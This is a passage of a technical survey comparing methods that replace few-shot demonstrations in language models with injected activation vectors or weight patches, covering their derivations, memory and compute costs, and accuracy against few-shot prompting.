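Saglam and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from encoding the task, not from fine-tuning. As evidence, they use a small GPT-2 model trained on synthetic regression, which fails when a prompt contains more examples than its pretraining prompts did. Training 96 head weights restored the model's accuracy, while a LoRA update with about 196,000 parameters did not notably improve it. But the failure comes from untrained positional encodings, which LoRA could not repair. The result is weak evidence about language tasks, where the head weights are trained directly on correct answers.

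Papers use the abbreviation LTV for the learned task vector, the learnable task vector, and the Linear Task Vector of Kwon and colleagues, which varies with the query. LTV means the linear method in the result tables of Woo and colleagues, and the learnable one in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*.

### Refining the vector without labels as the target

Iterative Vectors, which Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng introduced in 2025, improve an extracted vector without backpropagation. The method records how the demonstrations change the model's activations, repeatedly refines these differences, and injects the result at inference. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing*, describe the method as imitating gradient updates, with activation differences in place of gradients.

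LIVE, a 2024 method by Yingzhe Peng and colleagues for answering questions about images, uses gradient descent to train one vector per layer so that the model's output with the vectors matches its output with the demonstrations. The vectors are therefore trained to reproduce the mistakes of few-shot prompting as well. Replacing demonstrations with vectors is useful for images because a single image can take up hundreds of tokens, so demonstrations make the prompt long.

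### Computing a vector for each query

Adaptive Task Vectors (Joonseong Kang and colleagues, 2025) use a small language model to read the query and generate a vector for the larger model. The vector can therefore differ between queries on the same task, but the small model needs training data to learn how it should vary, and it must run for every query. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* reports that on English-to-French translation with Qwen3 4B, Adaptive Task Vectors scored 10.2% after training on 8 examples, 25.0% after 32 and 48.4% after 128. Task Operator scored 67.2% with 8 demonstrations and 32 unlabelled queries.

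The Linear Task Vector replaces the small model with a matrix. Kwon and colleagues start from the aim that predictions with the vector, $P_{\text{tv}}$, should match the few-shot predictions, $P_{\text{icl}}$, and measure the mismatch as

$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb E_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot\mid x)\ \|\ P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimising it directly would require many training steps, so they instead minimise the squared distance between the final hidden states with and without demonstrations, a problem with an exact solution. They prove that $d_{\text{NTP}}$ is at most a constant times the square root of the average squared distance, so a good fit to the states guarantees similar predictions.

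The vector for a query $x$ is $W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$, where $h_{\text{zs}}$ is the final state without demonstrations. To find $W$, the model processes 256 other queries, once with 30 demonstrations and once without. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, then gives

$$W = \arg\min_{W}\ \sum_{j=1}^{256}\big\|h_{\text{icl}}(x_j)-h_{\text{zs}}(x_j)-W h_{\text{zs}}(x_j)\big\|^2+\lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

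The 256 queries don't need labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, cutting them to 128 lowered average accuracy from 75.2% to 74.7%, and cutting to 64 lowered it to 72.2%.

Rewriting the solution shows what the matrix does. If the columns of $H$ are the 256 recorded zero-shot states, the vector for a new query is

$$W h_{\text{zs}}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{256} c_j(x)\,\big[h_{\text{icl}}(x_j)-h_{\text{zs}}(x_j)\big],\qquad c(x)=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top h_{\text{zs}}(x)$$

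The vector for a new query is a weighted sum of the shifts that the demonstrations caused on the 256 recorded queries. The weights depend on how the new query's state compares with the recorded queries' states, so queries that resemble different recorded ones get different vectors. The vector always lies in the span of the recorded shifts.

The matrix acts after the last layer, so it can only transform what the model computed without demonstrations. That suits sentiment classification, where the final state probably already separates positive reviews from negative ones and the matrix has to connect that distinction to the right labels. It is a poor fit for tasks where the model needs examples to begin the right computation.

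### Task Operator

Task Operator replays averages of the attention share $w$ and the retrieved value $b$ from the formula $u = w\,u' + b$ in every head. For a prompt such as "Input: cheese, Output:", with the two fields on separate lines, the method works as follows:

1. The model processes eight demonstrations followed by one of 32 unlabelled queries, and generates an answer. The method records $w$ and $b$ for every head and layer at each position of the query and the answer, then repeats this for the other queries.
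2. It averages the recordings by type of position. Each template token, such as "Input" or a colon, gets its own averages over the 32 prompts. All tokens of the query's content, such as "cheese", share one average per head, and so do all tokens of the generated answer.
3. For a new query without demonstrations, it applies these averages to each head's output before the output projection.

With $H$ heads in a layer and $c(t)$ for the type of position $t$, the new attention output is

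$$\text{Attn}_t \leftarrow \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\big(\bar w^{h}_{c(t)}\,u^{h}_t+\bar b^{h}_{c(t)}\big)$$

The method depends on the query through $u^h_t$, the head's own output. Operators in earlier layers have already changed the residual stream that each later layer receives, which should bring $u^h_t$ closer to the $u'$ of a real few-shot run.

Averaging introduces an error whenever heads respond differently to different queries. Suppose a head has $w = 0.5$ and $b = (0, 2)$ for "cheese", and $w = 0.25$ and $b = (0, 3)$ for "bread". The stored averages are 0.375 and (0, 2.5). If the head outputs (2, 0) for "cheese" before the change, Task Operator turns this into (0.75, 2.5), while the demonstrations would have produced (1, 2).

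The single average shared by all content tokens can be replaced with separate values for each of the first 12 content and output positions. In four models, this made no difference to translation and lowered accuracy on list reversal by 2 to 10 points, even though position matters in that task. The drop is probably due to noise, because 12 times as many values have to be estimated from the same 32 prompts.

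More demonstrations do not always help. As their number grows, they receive most of the attention and $w$ approaches zero, which makes the replay more sensitive to errors. Accuracy rose and then fell as demonstrations were added on two tasks, reversal and removing repeated letters. Splitting a large set into batches of eight, extracting an operator from each and averaging the operators avoided the decline.

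Removing parts of the operator can improve it. One can rank each site (a layer and position) by how much less likely the few-shot answer becomes when the operator is switched off there. With Qwen3 8B, keeping only the top 20% of sites raised accuracy on removing repeated letters from 65.6% to 82.8%. That cutoff was chosen by test accuracy, so the 82.8% is probably too high. Choosing the cutoff on validation prompts kept 40% of the sites and gave 75.0%. The lower-ranked sites evidently add noise as well as information.

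### Attention-Patching

Woo and colleagues do not separate attention into a share and a retrieved value, but fit their linear map directly to the demonstrations' total effect. Let $z_t$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer at position $t$, joined into one vector, and let $\delta_t$ be the change that demonstrations cause in the layer's attention output. The model of the effect is

$$\delta_t \approx \Delta W\,z_t+\Delta b$$

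Ridge regression again has an exact solution. With $\mu_z$ and $\mu_\delta$ for the averages over all calibration tokens, $C_{zz}$ for the covariance matrix of $z$, $C_{\delta z}$ for the covariance between the shift and $z$, and $\rho$ for the strength of the penalty,

$$\Delta W = C_{\delta z}\,(C_{zz}+\rho I)^{-1},\qquad \Delta b=\mu_\delta-\Delta W\mu_z$$

A one-dimensional example shows how this differs from a fixed vector. Suppose three calibration tokens have $z$ = 1, 2 and 3, and the demonstrations shift the output by 3, 5 and 7. The best fixed vector adds the average shift, 5, whatever $z$ is. With $\rho = 1/6$, the regression gives $\Delta W = 1.6$ and $\Delta b = 1.8$. For a new token with $z = 4$, it predicts a shift of 8.2. Continuing the pattern exactly would give 9, but the penalty keeps the slope below 2.

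The full procedure goes through the layers in order:

1. The model reads each calibration example, including its correct answer, after a fixed set of demonstrations. The method stores the attention outputs of every layer.
2. The model reads the same example without demonstrations. The method fits $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ for the first layer and applies them.
3. With that patch in place, the model reads the examples again, and the method fits the next layer. This continues to the top of the network.
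4. The method multiplies all the patches by one strength $\alpha$, chosen on held-out examples, and adds them to the model's output projections: $W_O \leftarrow W_O+\alpha\,\Delta W$ and $b_O \leftarrow b_O+\alpha\,\Delta b$.

Fitting the layers in order lets each one compensate for errors from earlier patches. The last step partly undermines this because all the fits use full-strength patches. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, the later layers receive activations different from those used to fit them.

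The method uses more labelled examples than a few-shot prompt. For classification, Woo and colleagues used 5 demonstrations and 25 calibration examples per class, plus 100 examples for choosing $\alpha$. Sorting news stories into four topics therefore took 220 labelled examples, while a few-shot prompt would contain only 20 of them. They used fewer for text generation, with 32 calibration examples. The method doesn't use the labels as a training target, which I2CL's calibration does, but it measures the shifts from text that includes the answers.

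### In-Context Routing

The methods above need new data for each task. In-Context Routing instead looks for changes in attention that many tasks share. Li, Li and colleagues ran 30,000 few-shot prompts through the model, drawn from five data sets covering news topics, sentiment, question types, and commonsense and physical reasoning. At each layer they recorded the last token's query and key vectors, concatenated across heads. Principal component analysis then gave the eight directions along which the query vectors varied most, $e_1,\dots,e_8$, and another eight for the keys, $f_1,\dots,f_8$.

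Pooling the five data sets should make shared directions stand out, because directions specific to one data set partly average out. This depends on the data sets being different enough, but there are only five, and in all of them the model chooses from a short list of answers.

For a new query $x$, a small frozen text encoder summarises the text, and a trained network called the router turns the summary into two sets of numbers. The weights $\alpha_i(x)$, between −1 and 1, set the influence of each direction in a layer, and the gates $\gamma_h(x)$, between 0 and 1, set how strongly each head responds. If $s^h_{t,j}$ is the score that determines how much token $t$ attends to token $j$ in head $h$, the new score is

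$$\tilde s^{\,h}_{t,j}=s^{\,h}_{t,j}+\gamma_h(x)\sum_{i=1}^{8}\alpha_i(x)\,(q_t\cdot e_i)(k_j\cdot f_i)$$

A positive $\alpha_i$ strengthens attention from tokens whose query vectors point along $e_i$ to tokens whose keys point along $f_i$. The change applies only in the last third of the layers, before the usual softmax.

The router learns from 25,000 labelled queries, 5,000 from each data set, while the language model stays frozen. Its main loss is the error on the correct answers. Other terms penalise large weights and gates, and predictions that are less certain than the zero-shot ones. The goal is a single router that also works on tasks outside its training data. The version presented at ICML 2026 is titled *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*.

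Unlike the other attention methods, routing can only redistribute attention among the query's own tokens when the prompt contains no demonstrations. In the formula $u = w\,u'+b$, it changes $u'$ but adds no $b$, so it cannot supply the target language of a translation. The translation test that compared Task Operator with Adaptive Task Vectors is consistent with this limitation. Routing scored 4.7% after training on 128 examples, while the generated vectors reached 48.4%. However, the test put routing at a disadvantage, because the method was designed for thousands of training queries.

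Much of the benefit on the training tasks seems to come from training the router on labels rather than from the extracted directions. With Llama 2 7B, routing raised average accuracy on the five data sets from 55.4% to 67.7%. Replacing the extracted directions with random ones still gave 63.9%, about 70% of the gain. The extracted directions mattered more on tasks outside the training data.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether choosing directions for each query matters, by giving all eight directions equal weight. Accuracy on news topics fell from 86.6% to 68.2%. But equal weights remove all preferences among directions, including any that are the same for every query in a task. Fixing the weights at their average for each task would have better tested whether they need to depend on the query.

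### When the change becomes a weight update

Adding the same vector to a layer's attention output at every position is equivalent to changing the bias of its output projection. I2CL is also equivalent to a weight update, since one could build its rescaling and context vectors into the weights and biases of the attention and MLP output projections. Hendel and colleagues' task vector is not equivalent to a weight update because it changes only one position, while a layer's weights apply to all positions.

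Attention-Patching takes the step explicitly. Once the patches are in the weights, no vector remains to inject, and every text that passes through the model gets the change until someone restores the original projections. The Linear Task Vector could become a weight update in the same way. If $W_{\text{lm}}$ is the matrix that turns the final state into token scores, then

$$W_{\text{lm}}\,(h_{\text{zs}}+W h_{\text{zs}})=W_{\text{lm}}(I+W)\,h_{\text{zs}}$$

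and $W_{\text{lm}}(I+W)$ could simply replace $W_{\text{lm}}$.

Task Operator also amounts to new projection weights, but these differ between template, content and output positions, so the software must track which kind of token it is processing. In-Context Routing changes how queries and keys match, and the change depends on the input, so no single set of weights could implement it.

The regression methods differ from fine-tuning in how they find the weights, though gradient descent can be used to fit the same targets. Kwon and colleagues trained LoRA this way to match the same few-shot hidden states as their linear map. With 10 demonstrations, the map was more accurate and faster to obtain. With 30 or 50, LoRA was more accurate but took about three times as long.

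The table lists what each method needs, with data amounts from the experiments described above.

| Method | Training or fitting | Data | Varies with the query | Tasks per fit | Extra parts at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned task vector | Gradient descent on labels | Labelled queries | No | One | Added vector |
| Learnable task vector | Gradient descent on labels | 10,000 samples | No | One | One vector per layer |
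| Iterative Vectors | Repeated refinement, no backpropagation | Demonstrations | No | One | Added vectors |
| LIVE | Gradient descent towards few-shot outputs | Queries with demonstrations | No | One | One vector per layer |
| Adaptive Task Vectors | Training a small language model | 8 to 128 examples in the comparison above | Yes | One in that comparison | Small language model |
| Linear Task Vector | Ridge regression | 30 demonstrations, 256 unlabelled queries | Yes | One | One matrix after the last layer |
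| Task Operator | Averaging | 8 demonstrations, 32 unlabelled queries | Yes | One | Scaling and bias for each head, by position type |
| Attention-Patching | Ridge regression | 30 labelled examples per class, plus 100 to set the strength | Yes | One | None after merging |
| In-Context Routing | Principal components and a trained router | 30,000 few-shot prompts, 25,000 labelled queries | Yes | Many | Text encoder, router and attention bias |

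## Storage and inference cost

These methods add anything from a single vector to a new matrix for every layer at inference. Whether they use less storage and compute than the demonstrations depends on how many tokens the demonstrations contain and whether the server already holds those tokens' keys and values in memory.

### Memory for demonstrations and for vectors

Li and colleagues compare methods by their cached parameters, the numbers a server must keep in memory to represent the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations contain $M$ tokens, and the model has $L$ layers and a residual stream of width $D$. In a standard transformer, each layer keeps $D$ numbers of keys and $D$ numbers of values for every token, so the KV cache for the demonstrations contains

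$$2MDL$$

numbers. A task vector or function vector has only $D$, because it enters the model at a single layer. An ICV has one vector per layer, or $DL$ numbers. I2CL has two vectors and four coefficients per layer, or $2DL + 4L$. None of the vectors grows with $M$, so I2CL takes the same memory whether it averages ten demonstrations or a thousand.

Llama 2 7B has $D = 4{,}096$ and $L = 32$. At two bytes per number, the cache for 1,000 demonstration tokens takes about 524 MB. A task vector takes 8 KB, an ICV 0.26 MB and I2CL 0.52 MB. Apart from its 128 coefficients, I2CL stores as much as the cache of one demonstration token.

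The difference is smaller in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, four attention heads share each set of keys and values, which cuts the cache to a quarter of its size but does not change the width of the residual stream. The cache for 1,000 tokens takes 131 MB, and I2CL's vectors take as much space as the cache for four tokens.

Some methods shorten the demonstrations instead of replacing them. Li and colleagues test one that keeps only the keys and values of the formatting and label words, and three that use a trained compressor. If such a method keeps one of every $K$ tokens, its cache has $2(M/K)DL$ numbers. Compressing 1,000 tokens tenfold would leave a 52 MB cache in Llama 2 7B, a hundred times as much as I2CL stores.

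Vectors also leave more of the model's context window free. Li and colleagues dropped two of their nine tasks from their GPT-2 XL tests because the model's window was too small.

### Methods that store more than a few vectors

Task Operator stores one scaling factor per head and a bias of width $D$, for every layer and every type of position. With $H$ heads and $c$ types of position, that makes

$$cL(D+H)$$

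numbers. The template "Input: …, Output:" has about five fixed tokens. The query's content and the generated answer add one type each, so $c$ is about 7. In Llama 3.1 8B this comes to 1.8 MB, as much as the cache of 14 tokens. Eight word pairs in this format contain roughly 70 tokens, so for single-word tasks the operator saves about four-fifths of an already small cache. The saving is larger when the demonstrations are long, although a longer template also increases $c$.

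In-Context Routing stores eight query directions and eight key directions for each layer it changes. In Llama 2 7B it changes the last 11 layers, so it stores about 720,000 numbers, or 1.4 MB at 16 bits. The text encoder takes more memory. Li, Li and colleagues use MiniLM, whose common sentence-embedding versions have 22 to 33 million parameters, or 44 to 66 MB at 16 bits. All tasks share the encoder, the router and the directions, so adding a task takes no extra memory.

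Attention-Patching needs far more, because each layer gets a full matrix and a bias:

$$L(D^2 + D)$$

In Llama 2 7B, the patches contain $LD^2$, or 537 million, numbers and take up 1.07 GB, about twice the cache of 1,000 tokens. The cache for $M$ demonstration tokens contains $2MDL$ numbers, so the patches take more memory than the cache they replace unless the demonstrations exceed $D/2$, or 2,048, tokens. Woo and colleagues measured costs on Llama 3.2 3B, where $D$ is 3,072 and three heads share each set of keys and values, which raises the threshold to $3D/2$, or 4,608, tokens.

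A server that handles only one task can merge the patches into the model's weights and discard the separate copy, so the 1.07 GB matters when a server has to switch between tasks. Keeping only the $k$ strongest directions of each patch would reduce the storage to about $2kDL$ numbers, as many as $k$ demonstration tokens take up in Llama 2 7B. Woo and colleagues truncated patches this way to study how they work. The memory saved would depend on how many directions a task needs.

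| What the server stores | Numbers | Size in Llama 2 7B | Equivalent in demonstration tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of 1,000 demonstration tokens | $2MDL$ | 524 MB | 1,000 |
| Task vector or function vector | $D$ | 8 KB | 1/64 |
| ICV, learnable task vector or LIVE | $DL$ | 0.26 MB | 1/2 |
| I2CL | $2DL + 4L$ | 0.52 MB | 1 |
| In-Context Routing, directions only | $16D$ in each of 11 layers | 1.4 MB | 3 |
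| Task Operator, seven position types | $7L(D+H)$ | 1.8 MB | 3.5 |
| Linear Task Vector | $D^2$ | 34 MB | 64 |
| Attention-Patching, not merged | $L(D^2+D)$ | 1,074 MB | 2,049 |

### Compute and delay when the demonstrations are reprocessed

Woo and colleagues measured compute and time to first token per query on GSM8K, using 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of demonstrations and averaging over 500 problems. Few-shot prompting took 10.2 times the compute of zero-shot prompting with the shortest demonstrations and 269 times with the longest. Its time to first token rose from 4.75 to 123 times the zero-shot delay. Attention-Patching stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 times the zero-shot level, as expected for a model that differs only in the values of its weights.

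These ratios depend on the query's length. A ratio of 10.2 with 1,000 demonstration tokens implies a query of about 110 tokens. If the query were a 1,000-token article, the same demonstrations would about double the compute. The ratios also seem to leave out most of the answer. Generating a worked solution of several hundred tokens would add a similar amount of compute with and without demonstrations, bringing the ratio much closer to one.

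The highest ratios come from prompts that were longer than necessary for GSM8K. Few-shot accuracy was 69.6% with 1,000 tokens of demonstrations and 69.7% with 16,000, so a user trying to save money would have chosen the shorter prompt.

Counting arithmetic operations can also underestimate delay. ICVs add almost no arithmetic but increase time to first token by 45 to 47%, because they add many small steps, each of which takes time to start and to move data. I2CL also makes small changes in every layer, using two scalar multiplications and an addition for each attention or MLP output, yet Li and colleagues report that it runs at zero-shot speed. Merging its changes into the weights would remove the extra steps.

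*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* reports that Task Operator, too, uses essentially the same compute per query as zero-shot prompting. The method applies its scaling and bias to every generated token, so any implementation overhead would recur throughout a long answer. In-Context Routing mainly adds a pass through the text encoder for each query. The encoder has 33 million parameters and Llama 2 7B has 6.7 billion, so this pass adds about 0.5% to the compute of reading the query. The language model doesn't use the router's output until the last third of its layers, so the encoder could run while the model processes the earlier ones.

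### Compute and memory traffic with a cached prefix

With prefix caching, the only extra compute for each query comes from attending to the cached demonstrations.

This overhead is easy to estimate. In a standard transformer layer, the attention matrices have about $4D^2$ weights and the MLP about $8D^2$. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a layer needs about $24D^2$ operations to process a token. Comparing that token's query vectors with $M$ cached keys takes $2MD$ operations, and averaging the values takes another $2MD$. The relative increase is

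$$\frac{4MD}{24D^2} = \frac{M}{6D}$$

The formula gives about 4% for 1,000 demonstration tokens in Llama 2 7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, it gives about 6% at 1,000 tokens and 90% at 16,000. The table lists these estimates beside Woo and colleagues' measurements, with zero-shot inference set to 1.

| Method | Quantity | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, demonstrations reprocessed | Compute, measured | 10.2 | 269 |
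| Few-shot, demonstrations reprocessed | Time to first token, measured | 4.75 | 123 |
| Few-shot, demonstrations cached | Compute, estimated | 1.06 | 1.9 |
| ICV | Time to first token, measured | 1.45–1.47 | 1.45–1.47 |
| Attention-Patching | Time to first token, measured | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

Prefix caching would therefore save almost all of the compute that Attention-Patching saves. At 1,000 tokens, few-shot prompting with a cache may produce its first token sooner than an ICV, because doing 6% more arithmetic probably causes less delay than the ICV's extra step at every layer.

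The cache still takes up memory, and the GPU has to read it to generate each token. When Llama 2 7B answers a single query, each step consists mostly of reading 13.5 GB of weights. Reading another 0.52 GB of cache for 1,000 demonstration tokens makes the step about 4% longer.

Servers usually process many queries in a batch and read the weights once for all of them. If the server reads the cached demonstrations separately for each of 32 queries, it reads 16.8 GB of cache per step, more than the weights. Software that reads a shared prefix once per batch avoids most of this traffic, but only if the queries use the same demonstrations. With 32 tasks, the server has to hold and read 32 caches. The I2CL vectors for all 32 tasks would take 17 MB.

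Demonstrations add a smaller share of compute and memory in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B is twice as wide as the 8B model, which halves $M/(6D)$ to about 2% for 1,000 tokens. The cache takes 328 MB, while the weights take about 140 GB. Vectors therefore save the most when a small model serves many tasks, or when the demonstrations are very long.

### One-off costs

Preparing a few-shot cache takes one pass over the demonstrations. Most of the vector methods also need some search or fitting, either for each task or once for the model.

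| Method | Once per model | Once per task |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | None | One few-shot run, then a search for the best layer |
| Function vector | About 200,000 runs to rank the heads of GPT-J | 100 few-shot runs |
| ICV | None | One run per text, then a search for the strength |
| I2CL | None | One run per demonstration, then 1–2 minutes of calibration on an A100 GPU |
| Task Operator | None | 32 few-shot answers |
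| Attention-Patching | None | Runs with and without demonstrations, a regression for each layer, and a search for the strength |
| In-Context Routing | 30,000 few-shot runs and 50,000 training passes | None |

The searches differ considerably in size. Li and colleagues chose the layer for a task vector using 32 held-out examples, so trying all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B takes 1,024 short runs. For the ICV, they first tried five strengths from 0.0001 to 1, then searched more finely between 0.01 and 0.1. They did this by hand, separately for each task, which takes little computation but does take someone's time.

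I2CL can reuse its calibrated coefficients when the demonstrations change. On the made-up task with random strings, the old coefficients gave 86.4% accuracy with new demonstrations, practically the same as with the original ones. Attention-Patching needs a new fit for each new set, because it fits its matrices to the effect of one particular set of demonstrations.

### How many queries it takes to break even

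If preparing a vector takes $C$ seconds, and each query then takes $t_{\text{vec}}$ seconds instead of $t_{\text{few}}$, the preparation pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{t_{\text{few}} - t_{\text{vec}}}$$

queries. I2CL on Llama 2 7B gives a rough example, with 90 seconds of calibration, 1,000 demonstration tokens and a classification task whose answer is one token. The 40 GB version of the A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 1.55 TB of memory per second.

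Without a prefix cache, processing the demonstrations takes about 13.4 trillion operations per query. At half the GPU's peak speed, this takes 0.086 seconds, so I2CL breaks even after about 1,050 queries. With a cache, I2CL saves only the time it takes to read 0.52 GB, about 0.34 milliseconds, and breaks even after roughly 270,000 queries.

The search for a task vector's layer is faster. Each run takes about 9 milliseconds, the time needed to read the weights, so 1,024 runs take about 9 seconds. The break-even points are then about 100 queries without a cache and 26,000 with one. Running the search in batches would lower both.

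These estimates assume single queries and one-token answers, and other conditions would favour vectors more. For a 100-token answer, the GPU reads the cache about 100 times, which would reduce I2CL's 270,000 queries to about 2,700 if the method worked equally well on such answers. Freed memory can also allow larger batches, which the formula does not count.

Woo and colleagues compared Attention-Patching with prefix caching on GSM8K, timing 500 queries with 512-token answers. Including the time to collect activations and run the regressions, Attention-Patching took less total time after about 25 queries with 8,000 tokens of demonstrations and after 9 with 16,000. Shorter demonstrations required more queries to break even. Excluding the time to collect activations, Attention-Patching was faster from the first query, even with the regressions included.

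The break-even points of 9 and 25 may be optimistic. With a cached prefix, the time saved per query should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the demonstrations. Doubling that length should therefore at most halve the break-even point, but it fell by almost two-thirds. Woo and colleagues also define the break-even point against explicit few-shot prompting but present the test as a comparison with prefix caching, so it is not entirely clear which baseline they used.

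The search for the patch strength could add much more. Their procedure tries 11 strengths on 100 held-out examples, which on GSM8K means generating 1,100 answers. They do not mention this search when they describe what calibration requires. If, for example, few-shot prompting with a cache took 20% longer per answer than Attention-Patching, it would take 5,500 queries to make up the time spent on the search. Using the same strength for every task would avoid the search but might reduce accuracy.

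### Serving several tasks at once

A server using a prefix cache can easily mix tasks in one batch, because each query attends to its own demonstrations. Fixed vectors also allow this if the server keeps a table of them and adds the right one to each query's activations. I2CL would also require looking up its coefficients, and Task Operator would need each token's position type.

Merging the changes into the weights removes this flexibility, since every query in a batch passes through the same weights. A server with merged patches must group queries by task and change the weights between groups, or keep a separate copy of the model for each task. Queries for a rare task would have to wait or run in a small, inefficient batch.

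Keeping the patches separate allows mixed batches but adds a multiplication by a $D \times D$ matrix in every layer. This takes $2D^2$ operations per token, one-twelfth of the layer's usual $24D^2$. Attending to $M$ cached tokens adds a fraction $M/(6D)$, which equals one-twelfth when $M = D/2$. In Llama 2 7B, an unmerged patch therefore takes as much compute and memory as 2,048 cached tokens. For shorter demonstrations, the cache takes less of both. A low-rank version of the patch would reduce the patch's requirements, and some serving software can already apply a different low-rank LoRA update to each query in a batch.

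In-Context Routing's router works from the query's text, so queries don't need task labels. This is convenient when users send many kinds of requests. However, the server must add a different term to the attention scores for each query, which may require changes to the optimised attention code that most servers use.

Vectors save the most memory when there are many tasks and each gets few queries. A thousand tasks with 1,000 demonstration tokens each would need 524 GB of cache in Llama 2 7B, far more than one GPU can hold. The server would have to delete caches and recompute them, or load them from slower storage. The I2CL vectors for all thousand tasks take 524 MB. But each task needs its own calibration, and at 90 seconds per task, calibrating them all would take 25 hours of GPU time.

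### Commercial APIs

All of these methods require access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues note that I2CL may not be feasible with commercial models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3, because users cannot read or change the models' activations. Woo and colleagues restrict Attention-Patching to models with open weights. The companies that run closed models could use such methods, but their customers normally send only text.

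For these customers, the practical alternative is prompt caching, the commercial form of prefix caching. Providers commonly charge less for input tokens already in the cache, though their terms differ and change often. If a cached token costs a fraction $f$ of the normal price, $M$ cached demonstration tokens add as much to the cost of each query as $fM$ new tokens. For example, if $f$ were 0.1, 1,000 cached tokens would cost the same as 100 new ones. A short set of examples may get no discount because it falls below the provider's minimum prompt length, and infrequent queries may arrive after the provider has deleted the cache.

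With an open model, the choice also depends on the serving software. Merged patches run on any server that can load modified weights. Methods that inject vectors during inference need code that intervenes at the right layers and positions and works with batching and the prefix cache. Injecting a vector at the query's tokens changes their keys and values in later layers, so the server must keep these separate from the cached keys and values for the same text without the vector. Otherwise, it could reuse the wrong ones for a later request.

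## Accuracy compared with few-shot prompting

The papers that introduced I2CL, Attention-Patching and Task Operator each compare several methods with few-shot prompting. In each paper, the new method has the best average score among the methods that leave the examples out of the prompt. The papers use different tasks, models and amounts of labelled data, so their scores are not directly comparable.

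### Nine classification tasks with Llama 2 7B

The I2CL comparison dates from 2024 and mainly shows how the early methods performed on the models of that time. Li and colleagues tested each method on 500 examples per task with five random seeds, using five demonstrations per class for most tasks. The tasks cover sentiment, emotion, hate speech, subjectivity, question types and topics.

| Method | Tuning beyond the demonstrations | Average accuracy | Share of few-shot gain |
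|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | None | 58.1% | 0% |
| ICV | Strength set by hand for each task | 64.4% | 35% |
| Task vector | 32 more examples to choose the layer | 66.2% | 44% |
| I2CL | None | 75.1% | 93% |
| Few-shot prompting | None | 76.4% | 100% |

Few-shot prompting beats I2CL by only 1.3 points on average across the nine tasks, largely because calibration put I2CL about 21 points ahead on Subj. On the other eight tasks, few-shot prompting averages 79.3% and I2CL 75.3%. I2CL falls furthest behind on EmoC, a task of classifying dialogues by emotion, where it scores 63.7% and few-shot prompting scores 75.5%.

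I2CL matched few-shot prompting on GPT-J, where both averaged 68.1%, and beat it on GPT-2 XL, where I2CL averaged 61.6% across seven tasks and few-shot prompting averaged 57.2%. But demonstrations helped these two older models little. Few-shot prompting raised GPT-2 XL's average by only 2 percentage points and made GPT-J worse at recognising subjectivity and hate speech.

For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports average accuracies of 81.3% for few-shot prompting and 81.2% for I2CL. However, the nine scores listed for each method average 72.2%, so the methods are still tied, but both reported averages are about nine points too high.

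### Twelve classification tasks on newer models

Woo and colleagues published a broader comparison in November 2026. It keeps five of the nine earlier tasks and adds seven, mostly multiple-choice questions about common sense and science, checking claims, and judging how two sentences relate. Each task has up to 500 test examples and is run with five random seeds. SITE uses gradient descent to learn how much to mix each attention head's output with a stored few-shot average.

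| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 73.5% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| Task vector | 71.3% | 81.5% | 66.0% | 67.7% | 73.7% |
| Function vector | 73.5% | 85.0% | 56.9% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| ICV | 74.5% | 82.2% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 72.7% |
| I2CL | 74.6% | 82.7% | 64.9% | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Iterative Vectors | 72.6% | 86.3% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 73.0% |
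| Linear Task Vector | 76.6% | 85.9% | 64.3% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| SITE | 77.9% | 85.1% | 69.4% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Attention-Patching | 80.7% | 87.3% | 70.4% | 82.7% | 80.3% |
| Few-shot prompting | 78.6% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 82.8% | 80.1% |

The older methods are unreliable across models. A function vector comes within 1.4 points of few-shot prompting in Mistral 7B but scores below zero-shot in Qwen3.5 0.8B. Iterative Vectors nearly match Attention-Patching in Qwen3.5 0.8B and Mistral 7B but fall below zero-shot in Llama 3.2 3B. Attention-Patching stays within about 2 points of few-shot prompting in every model. It also tends to help on the same tasks as few-shot prompting, and within each model the correlation between the two methods' gains over zero-shot is between 0.85 and 0.998.

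The methods did not all receive the same amount of labelled data. Few-shot prompting used five examples per class, while Attention-Patching used 30 per class and 100 more to choose its strength. The other vector methods follow their original papers, and Woo and colleagues do not list how many examples each one used. They also did not test a classification prompt containing all of Attention-Patching's examples, so it is unclear how few-shot prompting would do with equal data.

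Attention-Patching's lead over few-shot prompting in two of the models comes largely from one task, MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. SITE scored exactly 68.4% on it in all five runs on four of the models, while Iterative Vectors scored 31.6% in Llama 3.2 3B. The two scores add up to 100%, which suggests that the model gave every pair the same answer, "paraphrase" with SITE and "not paraphrase" with Iterative Vectors. Attention-Patching's 68.7% in Llama 3.2 3B is hardly better than a constant answer would score, but few-shot prompting scored only 50.7%. That difference accounts for 1.5 of the 2.1 points by which Attention-Patching leads in this model. In Qwen3.5 0.8B, MRPC accounts for the whole lead, and without it few-shot prompting averages 70.8% and Attention-Patching 70.6%.

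### Why I2CL fell behind

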